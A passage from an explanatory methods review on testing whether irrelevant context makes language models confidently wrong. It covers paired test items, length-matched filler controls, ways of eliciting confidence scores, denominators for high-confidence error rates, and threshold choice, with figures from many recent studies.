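Even a careful writer will produce some faulty pairs, and a few can badly distort the results. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) tested nine models on mathematical theorems that GPT-4o had reworded. Rewording differs from adding a distraction, but it must also leave the correct answer unchanged. One theorem was that if a number divides two others, it also divides their sum. GPT-4o turned this into the claim that a number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each". That is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. The answer key counted models as wrong when they correctly answered "false".

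Thomas and Thomas audited 15 rewordings of this type and found that seven were faulty. Removing them cut the failure rate for this type from 22.2% to about 11%, so about half of the apparent failures came from the test rather than the models. Faulty rewordings could distort a study of confidence even more. When a model detects a false statement, high confidence in its answer is justified, but every such answer would count as a high-confidence error.

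Thomas and Thomas also propose an inexpensive way to find faulty pairs. It flags a pair when most models, for example six out of nine, answer the original correctly but fail the altered version. They ran it with four models on 129 groups of problems from MathCheck, a published benchmark, and it flagged four altered problems. Removing these moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, because it had given the expected answer to three of the faulty problems while other models had not.

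The check misses faulty pairs when models give the expected answer anyway. Thomas and Thomas manually reviewed 40 of the MathCheck groups and found four other errors that the check had missed. In one, the rewording had changed four times a person's weight to eight times, but the models still gave the original answer, presumably because they inferred the intended meaning.

The check could also flag good distractors. A sentence that misleads eight models out of nine may be faulty, or it may just be very distracting. Deleting it automatically could therefore remove the strongest evidence in the study, so a person should read every flagged item. Ideally, two people would solve each distracted question without seeing the answer key and discuss any disagreement. They will sometimes disagree, as the two annotators in the FormInv audit did.

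It is best to finish checking the pairs before looking at the results. An experimenter who checks only the items that models got wrong will remove faulty pairs that exaggerate the effect of the irrelevant context but keep those that hide it, which makes the models look more robust than they are.

### Adding control versions

The distracted version is longer than the clean one, and length alone can lower accuracy. Levy and colleagues found that average accuracy across five models fell from 92% to 68% when they expanded the input to 3,000 tokens. Accuracy fell even when they only repeated the relevant paragraphs, which added no irrelevant text. Those models were from late 2023, but length still matters. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), long irrelevant input lowered the scores of four recent reasoning models on hard mathematics problems by 9% to 15%. The models also wrote much shorter reasoning.

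Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate length from distraction. They put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the information and the question. Llama-3.1-8B could still repeat both word for word on 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Replacing the essays with blank space still lowered accuracy. GPT-4o was less affected, losing 7 points on grade-school mathematics and 1 point on MMLU with 30,000 blank tokens. Du and colleagues also hid the extra tokens completely from two small models, so that only the distance between the information and the question increased. Accuracy still fell, by 21 points for Llama on MMLU.

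Liu disputes that last test. Hiding tokens leaves a gap in the position numbers that models use to track word order, and models never see such gaps in training. On the secret-code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered a small model's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it at all. Blank space can also lower accuracy. On MMLU, about 4,000 tokens of it took the same model from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of visible neutral text took it only to 57.5%. Liu recommends using visible neutral text as the control, such as random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. That seems right, though the evidence comes mostly from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

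The test therefore needs a third version of each question, with neutral filler of the same length in place of the distracting text. Suppose 1,000 clean questions produce 30 high-confidence errors, the filler versions produce 42, and the distracted versions produce 90. The extra length accounts for about 12 of the additional errors, and the content of the distracting text accounts for the other 48. Without the filler versions, all 60 would appear to come from that content. The filler is only a baseline, since even made-up words change some answers.

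For each question, the filler and the distracting text should go in the same place, because position also affects accuracy. Ghaffari and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B 40 real search questions, each with 20 documents. It answered 52.5% correctly when the useful document came first and between 32.5% and 40% when it came later. Levy and colleagues found that accuracy dropped much further when irrelevant text separated the two facts a model had to combine. If the experimenter tests several positions, each should occur equally often in both versions.

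Each question should also appear with several passages. A single passage may contain a word or number that happens to interfere with one question, and there would be no way to tell whether the question is easily disrupted or the passage is unusual. Zhang and colleagues used ten passages for this reason. Five may be enough for a smaller study if they vary in subject and wording.

Finally, the model should answer the clean question twice. Any flips between the two clean runs show how much the answers change by chance. Thomas and Thomas found almost no variation at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely next token. But Ghaffari and colleagues caution that hosted models aren't always perfectly repeatable even at temperature 0, and many people use models at higher temperatures. With two clean runs, five filler passages and five distracting passages, each question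 takes 12 calls to the model, or 6,000 calls for 500 questions.

### Running every version

All versions need the same instructions, answer format, length limit, temperature, reasoning effort and wording in the request for confidence. Soudani and colleagues introduced a difference by applying a ten-token limit only when there was a document, and a warning to ignore irrelevant information would introduce another if only the distracted version had it. Each call should start a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answer to the same question. The versions should also run in random order, so that if the company that runs the model changes it partway through, the change affects every version about equally.

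Failed calls are easy to overlook. In the experiment with 300 records, 35% of the calls to Claude Sonnet 4 failed because of usage limits or timeouts. In related runs, the failure rate rose with input length, from about 12% at 9,000 tokens to 60% at 35,000. The clean version of a question is shorter, so it is more likely to get an answer. If the experimenter averages only the answers that come back, the clean and distracted averages will cover different questions. The experimenter should repeat failed calls and, if one version of a question never gets an answer, leave out the other version too.

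## Obtaining a confidence score for each answer

Three common ways to get a confidence score are to ask the model for one, to read the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, and to ask the same question several times and count how often the answer recurs. The three scores often disagree, and irrelevant text can raise or lower each of them without changing how likely the answer is to be right.

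### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is a score that the model writes out on request. The request can accompany the question, so that the model replies "96, 90%", or it can come in a second step, after the model has answered. A second-step prompt could read:

> Someone gave the answer {answer} to the question {question}. What is the chance, from 0 to 100, that this answer is right? Write one whole number and nothing else.

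The experimenter divides the number by 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten labels instead, from "No chance" for 0 to 0.1 up to "Almost certain" for 0.9 to 1.0. The labels don't allow fine thresholds, because 0.91 and 0.99 are both "Almost certain".

Any model that returns text can state its confidence. Including the score in the same reply as the answer adds only a few tokens. Asking for it in a second step doubles the number of calls, from 6,000 to 12,000 for 500 questions with 12 runs each, though the extra replies are very short.

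The main weakness is saturation, where scores bunch together, usually near the top. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence scores more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. If a model gives 99% to its clean answers, its scores can barely rise when the text about shelves is added. And if every score clears the threshold, the high-confidence error rate equals the overall error rate.

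Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, looked at saturation closely. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B whether each of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions was correct, and computed

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities of those two replies. This score, called P(True), is a hybrid of stated confidence and token probability. It can take any value between 0 and 1, so one might expect it to spread out. But a third of all pairs of answers had exactly the same score. Any threshold low enough to accept a useful share of the right answers also accepted 24% of the wrong ones.

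They suspected that showing a claim to a model makes the model more confident in it, especially on subjects it knows little about, and they call this suggestibility. To test it, they had the model produce ten different answers to each question and rate each one separately. Only one answer can be right, so the ten scores should add up to about 1 at most. Answers that overlapped in meaning counted for less in the total. One question asked what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* keeps in her cello case. Qwen3-8B gave a score of 1.00 to its own answer, "a gun", but also to "a bomb" and "a jar of pickled gherkins", and the total for the ten answers was 5.91.

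On average, the totals were higher for questions that the model had answered wrongly. The same was true of GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. For example, GPT-4.1 stated 100% confidence in each of eight different answers to how many years a Tunisian mufti had held office. Some wrong answers had totals near zero, so the models did not give high confidence to everything.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct for suggestibility by dividing the score by the total whenever the total is above 1, which lowers the score for "a gun" from 1.00 to 0.17. Their full method, DINCO, averages this corrected score with an agreement score. It cut Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error on the trivia questions from 0.240 to 0.097. They use "distractors" to mean rival answers, not irrelevant context.

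Suggestibility matters for paired items because a second-step prompt shows the model its own answer. Some of a model's 97% confidence in 101 may come from seeing 101 in the prompt rather than from the question about the shelves. Consistent with this, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) finds that the internal components behind stated confidence respond to the answer the model has committed to, but hardly at all to whether that answer is correct.

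### How wording moves stated confidence

How a model is asked for its confidence can affect the score more than the question it is answering. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried several ways of asking. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps, Llama-3-8B's average confidence was 43% when it answered at once and 92% when it first thought step by step. On another set of questions, asking for a confidence score at each step lowered the same model's average from 87% to 61%.

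They then searched for small changes to the prompt, such as synonyms and typos, that would lower the model's confidence while roughly keeping the meaning. They often found changes that worked, which typically lowered confidence by about 20 points and frequently changed the answer too. This shows that stated confidence is fragile, but it is a worst case, because these changes were selected to lower confidence and ordinary irrelevant text is not.

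Another of their results may be closer to what happens with irrelevant text. They tested altered questions that other researchers had designed to cause wrong answers, but not to change confidence. Accuracy fell, but average stated confidence fell by at most 5%. If irrelevant text works like this, stated confidence will stay about the same while the answers get worse.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the tone of a prompt can also raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's token probabilities. Telling the model to report its internal probabilities doesn't make it do so. An irrelevant passage written in a very assured style might raise the score in the same way, which is a reason to vary the style of the added passages.

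### The probability of the answer tokens

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If a model writes 101 as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the answer's probability is 0.72.

This score requires no extra calls, but the experimenter needs the token probabilities. Models that run on the experimenter's own computers provide them. Some companies return the probabilities of the top few tokens at each position, and others return only text.

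Products shrink as answers get longer, so many studies use an average instead. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, include the mean log-probability among the scores they test:

(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T),

where T is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_T are their probabilities. Raising e to this power turns it back into a number between 0 and 1.

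The average also depends on length, and can rise when a reply gets longer even if the model is no more confident in its answer. Suppose a model replies only "101", as one token with a probability of 0.60, so the score is 0.60. With irrelevant text added, it replies "There are 101 pencils in the shop." If the seven other tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the average rises to 0.93, though the model is no more confident in the number. The product falls slightly, to 0.56. The simplest fix is to require the same fixed answer format with and without the irrelevant text, and score only the tokens of the final answer.

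That fix doesn't help much if the model reasons before it answers. Once it has written "96 + 5 = 101", the 101 on the last line is nearly certain because the model only has to copy it. The uncertainty was in the earlier decision to add the shelves. Stated confidence or agreement is a better choice for such models.

The same answer can also be written in several ways. If the added passage spells out its numbers, some of the probability may move from "96" to "ninety-six", lowering the score for "96" even though both are the same right answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin note that this kind of score depends on answers having a standard form, as multiple-choice letters do but long explanations don't.

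Zhou and colleagues also studied how context affects token uncertainty. They took questions from two public datasets and had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the supporting passages to contain plausible falsehoods. Three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times under each of three conditions: with no passage, with the correct passage and with the false one. The most informative questions were those that a model mostly got right with no passage and mostly got wrong with the false one. Uncertainty stayed low in these wrong answers, and for some models it fell, when ideally it would have risen.

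The false passages argued for a wrong answer, so this isn't a test of irrelevant context. Zhou and colleagues also used an unusual measure of uncertainty. They computed it from logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, and it falls as the logits grow. Adding 10 to every logit would therefore lower the measured uncertainty without changing any of the probabilities. In their opening example, the logit of the first token in the model's answer rises from 30.6 with no context to 45.3 with a false claim, while the token's probability rises from about 98% to nearly 100%.

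They also averaged uncertainty over only the least uncertain tokens in each response. A longer response has more tokens to choose from, so this average can fall just because the model writes more. An experimenter comparing two arms would do better to use the probabilities of the answer tokens.

### Agreement among repeated answers

The third score needs only text. The experimenter takes the answer to be scored, asks the same question K more times, and computes

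agreement = (1 + number of repeats that match the answer) / (K + 1).

If a model answers 101 and six of nine repeats also give 101, seven of the ten answers agree and the score is 0.70. The temperature has to be above zero for the repeats to vary, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin used 1. They also used a small language model to decide whether two answers meant the same thing, which matters little for numbers but a lot for names and phrases.

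Agreement requires the most calls of the three, since collecting ten answers for each run turns the 6,000 calls into 60,000. Ten answers also allow only ten possible scores, so there are many ties, and all ten must match to reach a threshold of 0.95. More repeats give finer scores but may not give better ones. For Qwen3-8B, increasing to 100 answers per question hardly improved calibration.

If irrelevant text misleads a model in the same way every time, the model will look certain. Agreement between replies can also change because of how replies are cut off or matched. If the added text makes replies longer, more of them will hit the length limit before reaching an answer. If it makes the model write "101 (excluding the shelves)" in some replies and "101" in others, a crude matching rule will count these as different answers.

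### Comparing the scores on the same questions

Wang and Stengel-Eskin computed several scores for the same models. In the table, the first number is the expected calibration error (lower is better). The second is the error-detection AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing). The first two models answered SimpleQA questions, and the other two answered easier trivia questions.

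| Score | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | not reported | not reported | 0.310 / 0.791 | 0.226 / 0.773 |
| P(True) | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.189 / 0.826 |
| Answer probability | 0.263 / 0.800 | 0.098 / 0.773 | 0.149 / 0.819 | 0.243 / 0.764 |
| Agreement | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.065 / 0.808 |

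No confidence score was best in every case. Asking GPT-4.1 whether it was right worked badly, and its answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. For Llama 3.2 3B, P(True) separated them best. Zhou and colleagues also got mixed results, with the mean log-probability beating P(True) in six of nine combinations of model and dataset. All these results come from questions without irrelevant text, so they don't show which score would work best when it is added.

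### Whether a score responds to the answer

A confidence score should be the same for answers that mean the same thing and different for answers that don't, such as 96 and 101. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested this with ten kinds of score and 11 models by sampling ten answers to each question and comparing their scores. They also reworded the instructions, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and checked whether the score stayed the same when the answer did.

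Most scores passed the first two tests easily but did badly on the third. On PopQA, stated confidence scored 0.98 out of 1 for steadiness under rewording, but the gap between answers with different meanings was only 0.07 larger than the gap between equivalent answers. This difference was 0.20 for answer probability and 0.25 for P(True). For stated confidence on a set of science questions, it was 0.03. Xia and colleagues didn't test agreement, because their method already relies on repeated answers.

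Xia and colleagues' reworded instructions shifted stated confidence much less than Obadinma and Zhu's changes did. The two findings are compatible because Xia and colleagues used a few mild rewordings and kept only the cases where the answer stayed the same, while Obadinma and Zhu searched for harmful changes, which often altered the answer.

Paired items are hard to interpret if the model's stated confidence barely changes from one answer to another, which is a serious problem. Suppose the model states 95% confidence in the answer 96 in the clean arm and 95% confidence in the answer 101 in the distracted arm. It may have become wrongly sure of 101, or it may state about 95% for any answer to this question. An experimenter can check by asking the model to rate its confidence in a few obviously wrong answers, such as 7 pencils. If these also get 95%, the score is useless for the experiment.

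Xia and colleagues also ran a simulation that shows why the usual measures can miss this. Each question had a difficulty between 0 and 1, and each answer to it was right with probability 1 minus the difficulty. A score equal to this probability, whichever answer the model gave, had an expected calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Both values look excellent, even though the score would be the same for 96 and 101 as answers to the same question.

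### Confidence and difficulty

A score that ignores the answer is really a rating of the question. The distinction is easy to lose, because these three requests sound alike:

- How hard is this question?
- How likely are you to answer this question correctly?
- How likely is it that 101 is the correct answer to this question?

Only the last elicits confidence in an answer. The second elicits a forecast, which the model can make without working out an answer.

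In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured a question's difficulty by the share of eight models that got it wrong. They then tested how well signals from one model tracked that share on two sets of competition mathematics problems. The rank correlations were 0.47 and 0.39 for the model's difficulty ratings, 0.39 and 0.29 for its forecasts, and 0.24 and 0.26 for token entropy. They call the forecast "numerical uncertainty", though some of their prompts tell the model not to solve the problem. The correlations for token entropy may be lower because they averaged it over the whole response, including the reasoning and formatting.

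The best signals of difficulty were the length of the solution and how often the answer changed when the problem was reworded, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.57. Even among problems that the model solved, its answers changed more on those that were hard for other models. These signals are useful for estimating difficulty, but a model can still answer a hard question correctly or an easy one incorrectly.

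One of their examples asks for (x + 2)² given that √(x + 2) = 2. Qwen3-8B chose option D, but the correct option was B. The other seven models answered correctly, so it would be accurate to rate the question "easy" but a mistake to have high confidence in D. When Bao and colleagues reworded the problem seven times, Qwen3-8B chose B every time. Those seven answers agree perfectly with each other, but none matches D, so an agreement score must compare the repeats with the answer it is scoring. The formula above does this and would give D a score of 1/8.

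Irrelevant text may well change how hard a question looks. Three pages about a shop's history could make the pencil question seem harder, or easier because there is so much information. Either effect could change a forecast even if the model then gives the same answer.

### Collecting scores in both arms

The request for confidence has to have the same wording and come at the same point in both arms. If the model states its confidence along with the answer in one arm and in a second step in the other, this difference in timing could easily affect the scores more than the shelves do. The model should also see the same amount of its own work in both arms, either just the answer or the full reasoning.

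An experimenter who asks for confidence in a second step has to decide whether to keep the irrelevant text visible. *Reasoning Shift* took partly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and asked the model for its confidence, both with and without the added context. The same reasoning got higher scores on average when the context was present, so the visible text by itself raised the model's stated confidence.

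Keeping the irrelevant text visible during the rating matches real use, while hiding it isolates the text's effect on the answer. Both versions are worth running for at least some questions. If the answer 101 gets a confidence of 0.95 with the irrelevant text about shelves visible, and 0.85 when the model sees only the original question and the answer, then 0.10 of the confidence comes from having that text in view during the rating. The experimenter should choose which version supplies the main result before seeing the data.

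Some replies won't contain a usable score. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that after one rewording of the prompt, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's replies on a sentiment test contained a readable confidence score, and under 5% did on two other tests. Smaller failures are harder to notice. For example, a reply of "1" could mean 1% or a probability of 1, so the prompt should specify the scale and the software should reject any score outside it.

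Bao and colleagues tried up to three prompt wordings until one produced a readable score. This loses less data, but if distracted questions need more attempts, the wording will differ between the two arms. Repeating the same prompt and recording the number of attempts for each version of the question is safer. If one version still has no score, the experimenter can leave the pair out of the confidence comparison, keep it in the accuracy comparison, and report the number of missing scores in each arm.

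Refusals should stay separate from wrong answers here too. "I don't know, 100%" is not a high-confidence error, and ten refusals agree perfectly without giving an answer. How missing answers are counted can change an agreement score a lot. In one case from Bao and colleagues, two of seven replies said A, three said B and two contained no answer. They counted the missing answers as disagreeing with everything, so 4 of the 21 possible pairs matched, or 19%. Leaving out the missing answers would have given 4 of 10, or 40%. If irrelevant text causes more missing answers, leaving them out could make the model look more consistent than it is.

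Finally, it is best to report both stated confidence and token probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* compared the two on the same items and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average. With a gap that large, a result could depend entirely on which score the experimenter collected. If both scores rise on the wrong answers when the irrelevant context is added, the model has probably become more confident in them. If only stated confidence rises, the wording or the visible text is a more likely cause.

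Where a company doesn't return token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers can serve as the second score. It can be measured on a random sample of the questions. Nine repeats for each of the 12 runs would take 10,800 extra calls for 100 questions, compared with 54,000 for all 500.

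## Counting high-confidence errors

Once every answer has a confidence score, an experimenter can count the high-confidence errors in each arm. For a threshold t, the high-confidence error rate is

H(t) = (wrong answers with confidence of at least t) / (questions asked).

The effect of the irrelevant context is H(t) in the distracted arm minus H(t) in the clean arm. At a threshold of 0.9, the clean arm of the invented table has 30 high-confidence errors in 1,000 questions, a rate of 3.0%. The distracted arm's rate is 2.5% in the hesitant case and 9.0% in the confident case, so the effects are −0.5 and +6.0 percentage points, although accuracy fell by six points in both cases.

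The number of questions asked includes those the model declined to answer. A model can lower its rate of high-confidence errors by declining more often, so the number of refusals in each arm should appear next to the rate.

### One count, three denominators

Papers often report two other quantities under similar names. Both start from the same count of confident wrong answers and divide it by something else. It helps to sort the answers into four groups, as Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) do for image classifiers in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*. For the confident case, the groups are:

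| | Confidence of 0.9 or more | Confidence below 0.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 590 | 190 | 780 |
| Wrong | 90 | 130 | 220 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

Dividing the 90 confident wrong answers by all 1,000 questions gives the high-confidence error rate. Dividing by the 220 wrong answers instead gives the share of errors that are confident, and dividing by the 680 confident answers gives the error rate among confident answers.

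| Quantity | Question it answers | Clean arm | Hesitant case | Confident case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence error rate | How often does asking a question produce a confident mistake? | 3.0% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| Share of errors that are confident | When the model is wrong, how often does its confidence give no warning? | 18.8% | 11.4% | 40.9% |
| Error rate among confident answers | When the model is confident, how often is it wrong? | 5.0% | 5.0% | 13.2% |

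The name of a measure doesn't reliably show its denominator. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) describe their "High-Confidence Error Rate" as a percentage of incorrect verdicts, which sounds like a share of errors, but they divide by all 60 of their legal cases. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 19 cases (31.7%), Perplexity in 9 (15.0%) and ChatGPT in 4 (6.7%). The prompt told each system to answer as a senior judge, which John and colleagues acknowledge may have raised confidence.

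The share of errors that are high-confidence goes by several names, including "uncertainty false positive rate" and "silent-failure rate". Sánchez's figure of 72% for the full folder of documents was also a share of errors. This share limits how many errors a confidence check can catch, because the check can't detect a mistake that looks certain. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) sampled five answers to each question from systems that search for information before answering. With an ordinary text search, the five answers agreed in 59% of the errors, so a check for disagreement could catch at most 41%.

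Gharoun and colleagues also describe a combined score, "uncertainty accuracy", which adds the confident right answers to the hesitant wrong ones and divides by the total. They warn that it can improve just because a model gives more confident right answers, which usually far outnumber the confident wrong ones. In the invented table, the score is 70% in the clean arm, 67% in the hesitant case and 72% in the confident case, so the confident case scores best even though it has three times as many high-confidence errors as the clean arm.

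### How the three can disagree

The high-confidence error rate equals the overall error rate multiplied by the share of errors that are high-confidence. If irrelevant text causes many new errors and most of them are low-confidence, the high-confidence error rate can rise while that share falls.

Suppose the number of errors in 1,000 answers doubles from 160 to 320, and the number of confident errors rises from 30 to 45. Confident errors then rise from 3.0% to 4.5% of all answers, but fall from 18.8% to 14.1% of errors. A paper that reported only the share of errors would appear to show an improvement. There is an improvement in one sense, because low confidence now flags a larger share of the errors, but users would see 50% more confident errors.

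The high-confidence error rate also equals the proportion of answers that are confident multiplied by the error rate among those answers. A model can therefore have few confident errors because it is rarely confident. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) gives counts at a threshold of 0.8 for two models, Jev and Laya, that sort text into categories. On MASSIVE, a set of requests to a voice assistant, Jev made 43 confident errors in 735 confident answers (5.9%), while Laya made 27 in 89 (30.3%). If both models sorted the same requests, Jev had the higher high-confidence error rate, even though its confident answers were correct much more often than Laya's.

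The high-confidence error rate is the best main result for measuring the effect of irrelevant context because its denominator is the same in both arms. The other two quantities divide by the number of errors and the number of confident answers, both of which the irrelevant text changes, but they help explain why the rate moved.

### The risk of acting on confident answers

If a company acts on every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9, its risk is the error rate among those answers. In the clean arm it acts on 60% of the answers, and 5.0% of those are wrong. In the confident case it acts on 68%, and 13.2% of those are wrong. The irrelevant text has increased both figures, and the confidence scores would give the company no warning.

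In the hesitant case, the company acts on only 50% of the answers, and its risk stays at 5.0%. The harm is extra work, because people have to check 500 answers instead of 400.

A company that can't do that extra work, because its staff can check only 400 answers, has to act on the 600 most confident ones unchecked, whatever their scores. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), which tests a model for medical images, defines risk in this way, as the error rate among a fixed fraction of the most confident decisions. In the hesitant case, the 600 would include all 500 answers at 0.95 and 100 of those at 0.75. About 49 would be wrong, a risk of 8.2%. Irrelevant text therefore raised the risk by more than half with a fixed workload, though it left the risk unchanged with a fixed threshold. In the confident case, the risk is 13.2% with either method.

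A confidence threshold that is safe for one kind of question may not be safe for another. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) measured how often one model that doesn't generate text was wrong when its confidence was at least 0.9. The error rate was 3.9% on biology questions, 7.5% on cybersecurity questions and 38.1% on questions about scientific papers. The last figure comes from only 21 answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 59%, but even the lower end is far above the other two rates. A study of irrelevant context should therefore report the error rate for each dataset as well as the total.

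### Choosing the threshold

The threshold should ideally come from the decision that depends on it. If checking an answer costs $1 and an uncaught mistake costs $10, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%, which gives a threshold of 0.9. If a mistake costs $20, the threshold is 0.95. This calculation assumes that the confidence scores match the actual chance of being correct, so the result is only a sensible starting point.

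The experimenter should fix the threshold before seeing the results, because the choice can reverse them. The invented table gives these high-confidence error rates at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Clean arm | Hesitant case | Confident case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.7 | 9.0% | 8.5% | 16.0% |
| 0.9 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 9.0% |

Every answer meets the 0.5 threshold, so the first row is the ordinary error rate, and the two distracted cases look equally bad. At 0.7 and 0.9, the hesitant case does slightly better than the clean arm. An experimenter who picked the threshold after seeing the results could use the same answers to report either harm or a small benefit.

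If no costs are available for setting the threshold, the experimenter can set it using separate questions. *CropCop* (2026), a paper on identifying plant diseases from photographs, chose thresholds on one set of images so that the model would accept a planned share of them, then applied those thresholds once to the test images. With a target of 95%, the compressed model accepted 94.82% of the test images and was right on 99.67% of those. For paired items, the experimenter should set the threshold on clean questions and use it in both arms. Setting a new threshold for the distracted arm could hide a general rise in confidence. A company also usually couldn't apply a separate threshold in practice, because it can't tell which of its inputs contain irrelevant text.

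Error counts are also worth reporting at several confidence thresholds, with one named in advance as the main one. *CropCop* found 82 wrong predictions with a confidence above 0.95, 18 above 0.99 and none above 0.999. Someone who looked only at the 0.999 threshold would conclude that the model never makes confident errors.

Stated confidence causes a further problem because models often repeat a few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about academic subjects, grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. The two Llama 4 models gave exactly 90 on 36% and 39% of the questions. At a threshold of 0.9, all those answers count as confident if the rule is "at least 0.9", but none do if it is "above 0.9". Papers use both rules, and Dai and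 Wang use "above".

Small shifts in confidence also look large when the threshold is a number the model often reports. If irrelevant text moved a Llama 4 model's usual reply from 90 to 85, more than a third of its answers would stop counting as confident. The high-confidence error rate could fall sharply even though the usual reply had dropped only five points. The experimenter can use a short trial run to find which numbers a model favors, then place the threshold between them, at 0.92 for instance.

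Moving the threshold doesn't help when a model's most common confidence score is the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. About 14% of all its answers were wrong despite a confidence of 100, and no threshold could exclude them without rejecting every answer. A different scale may help a little. Dai and Wang found that asking for a number from 0 to 20 made confidence somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones in every model they tested. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to 18 on that scale.

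### Medical questions with warnings and missing answers

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) called the high-confidence error rate the "Unsafe Confident Error Rate". They gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for an answer and a confidence score for each. They then divided the number of wrong answers with confidence above 0.8 by the total number of questions.

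In one experiment, researchers added warnings of increasing strength to the questions. The mildest said that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. The options and correct answers stayed the same. The middle columns give the high-confidence error rate, and the last column gives accuracy with no warning and with the strongest warning.

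| Model | No warning | Mild | Moderate | Strong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.4% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 82.8% → 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 13.6% | 12.8% | 13.0% | 78.4% → 80.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8% | 22.6% | 21.8% | 16.2% | 70.6% → 68.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.2% | 21.8% | 22.6% | 21.2% | 75.0% → 75.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 49.2% | 48.8% | 49.2% | 49.8% → 49.6% |

Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the warnings didn't meaningfully reduce any model's confidence. That seems right for Llama 3 and Mistral but too strong for GPT-4o-mini. With the strongest warning, GPT-4o-mini's high-confidence error rate fell by about a third, even though its accuracy also fell by 2.4 points. The share of its errors made with high confidence dropped from 84% to 51%.

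The threshold of 0.8 suits some of these models better than others. Mistral's average confidence was 0.987 without a warning, so nearly all its wrong answers counted as confident, and its rate of confident errors (49.8%) was almost the same as its overall error rate (50.2%). GPT-5's average confidence was 0.809, close to the threshold. The paper's formula includes scores of exactly 0.8, but its description of the results includes only scores above 0.8. If GPT-5 often answered 0.8, its low rate could depend on whether those answers were counted.

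In the other experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so a model that chose any of the remaining medical options was wrong. The high-confidence error rate rose from 3.4% to 18.6% for GPT-5, from 18.0% to 42.8% for GPT-4o, from 24.8% to 42.4% for GPT-4o-mini and from 49.8% to 76.0% for Mistral. GPT-5 was less accurate than GPT-4o, choosing a wrong option on 80.8% of the questions compared with 61.8%, but it made fewer than half as many high-confidence errors.

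Llama 3 has the highest rate of high-confidence errors at 82.8%, but this conflicts with another result. According to the paper, Llama 3 chose a wrong option on only 79.8% of the questions, and high-confidence errors can't outnumber total errors. It also chose "insufficient information" on 15.6%, which leaves 4.6% unaccounted for. The numbers would be consistent if those remaining replies were unreadable and counted as wrong.

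The paper's main finding, a substantial increase in confident errors, comes from removing the answer. That changes what the correct answer is, so the finding isn't direct evidence about irrelevant text. The warnings aren't irrelevant either, since they concern how sure the model should be, but adding them is closer to a paired test because the question and the correct answer stay the same. With the warnings, the rate of confident errors fell or barely changed.

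### Damaged text, pictures and sound

*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the share of errors. The researchers used 273 multiple-choice questions, each with a picture or video and a soundtrack, and damaged the inputs. The heaviest damage combined missing words in the question, visual noise and silenced stretches of audio. For four models, they also examined confidence, which each model gave as "low", "medium" or "high". The threshold is therefore the label "high", which each model applies by its own standard.

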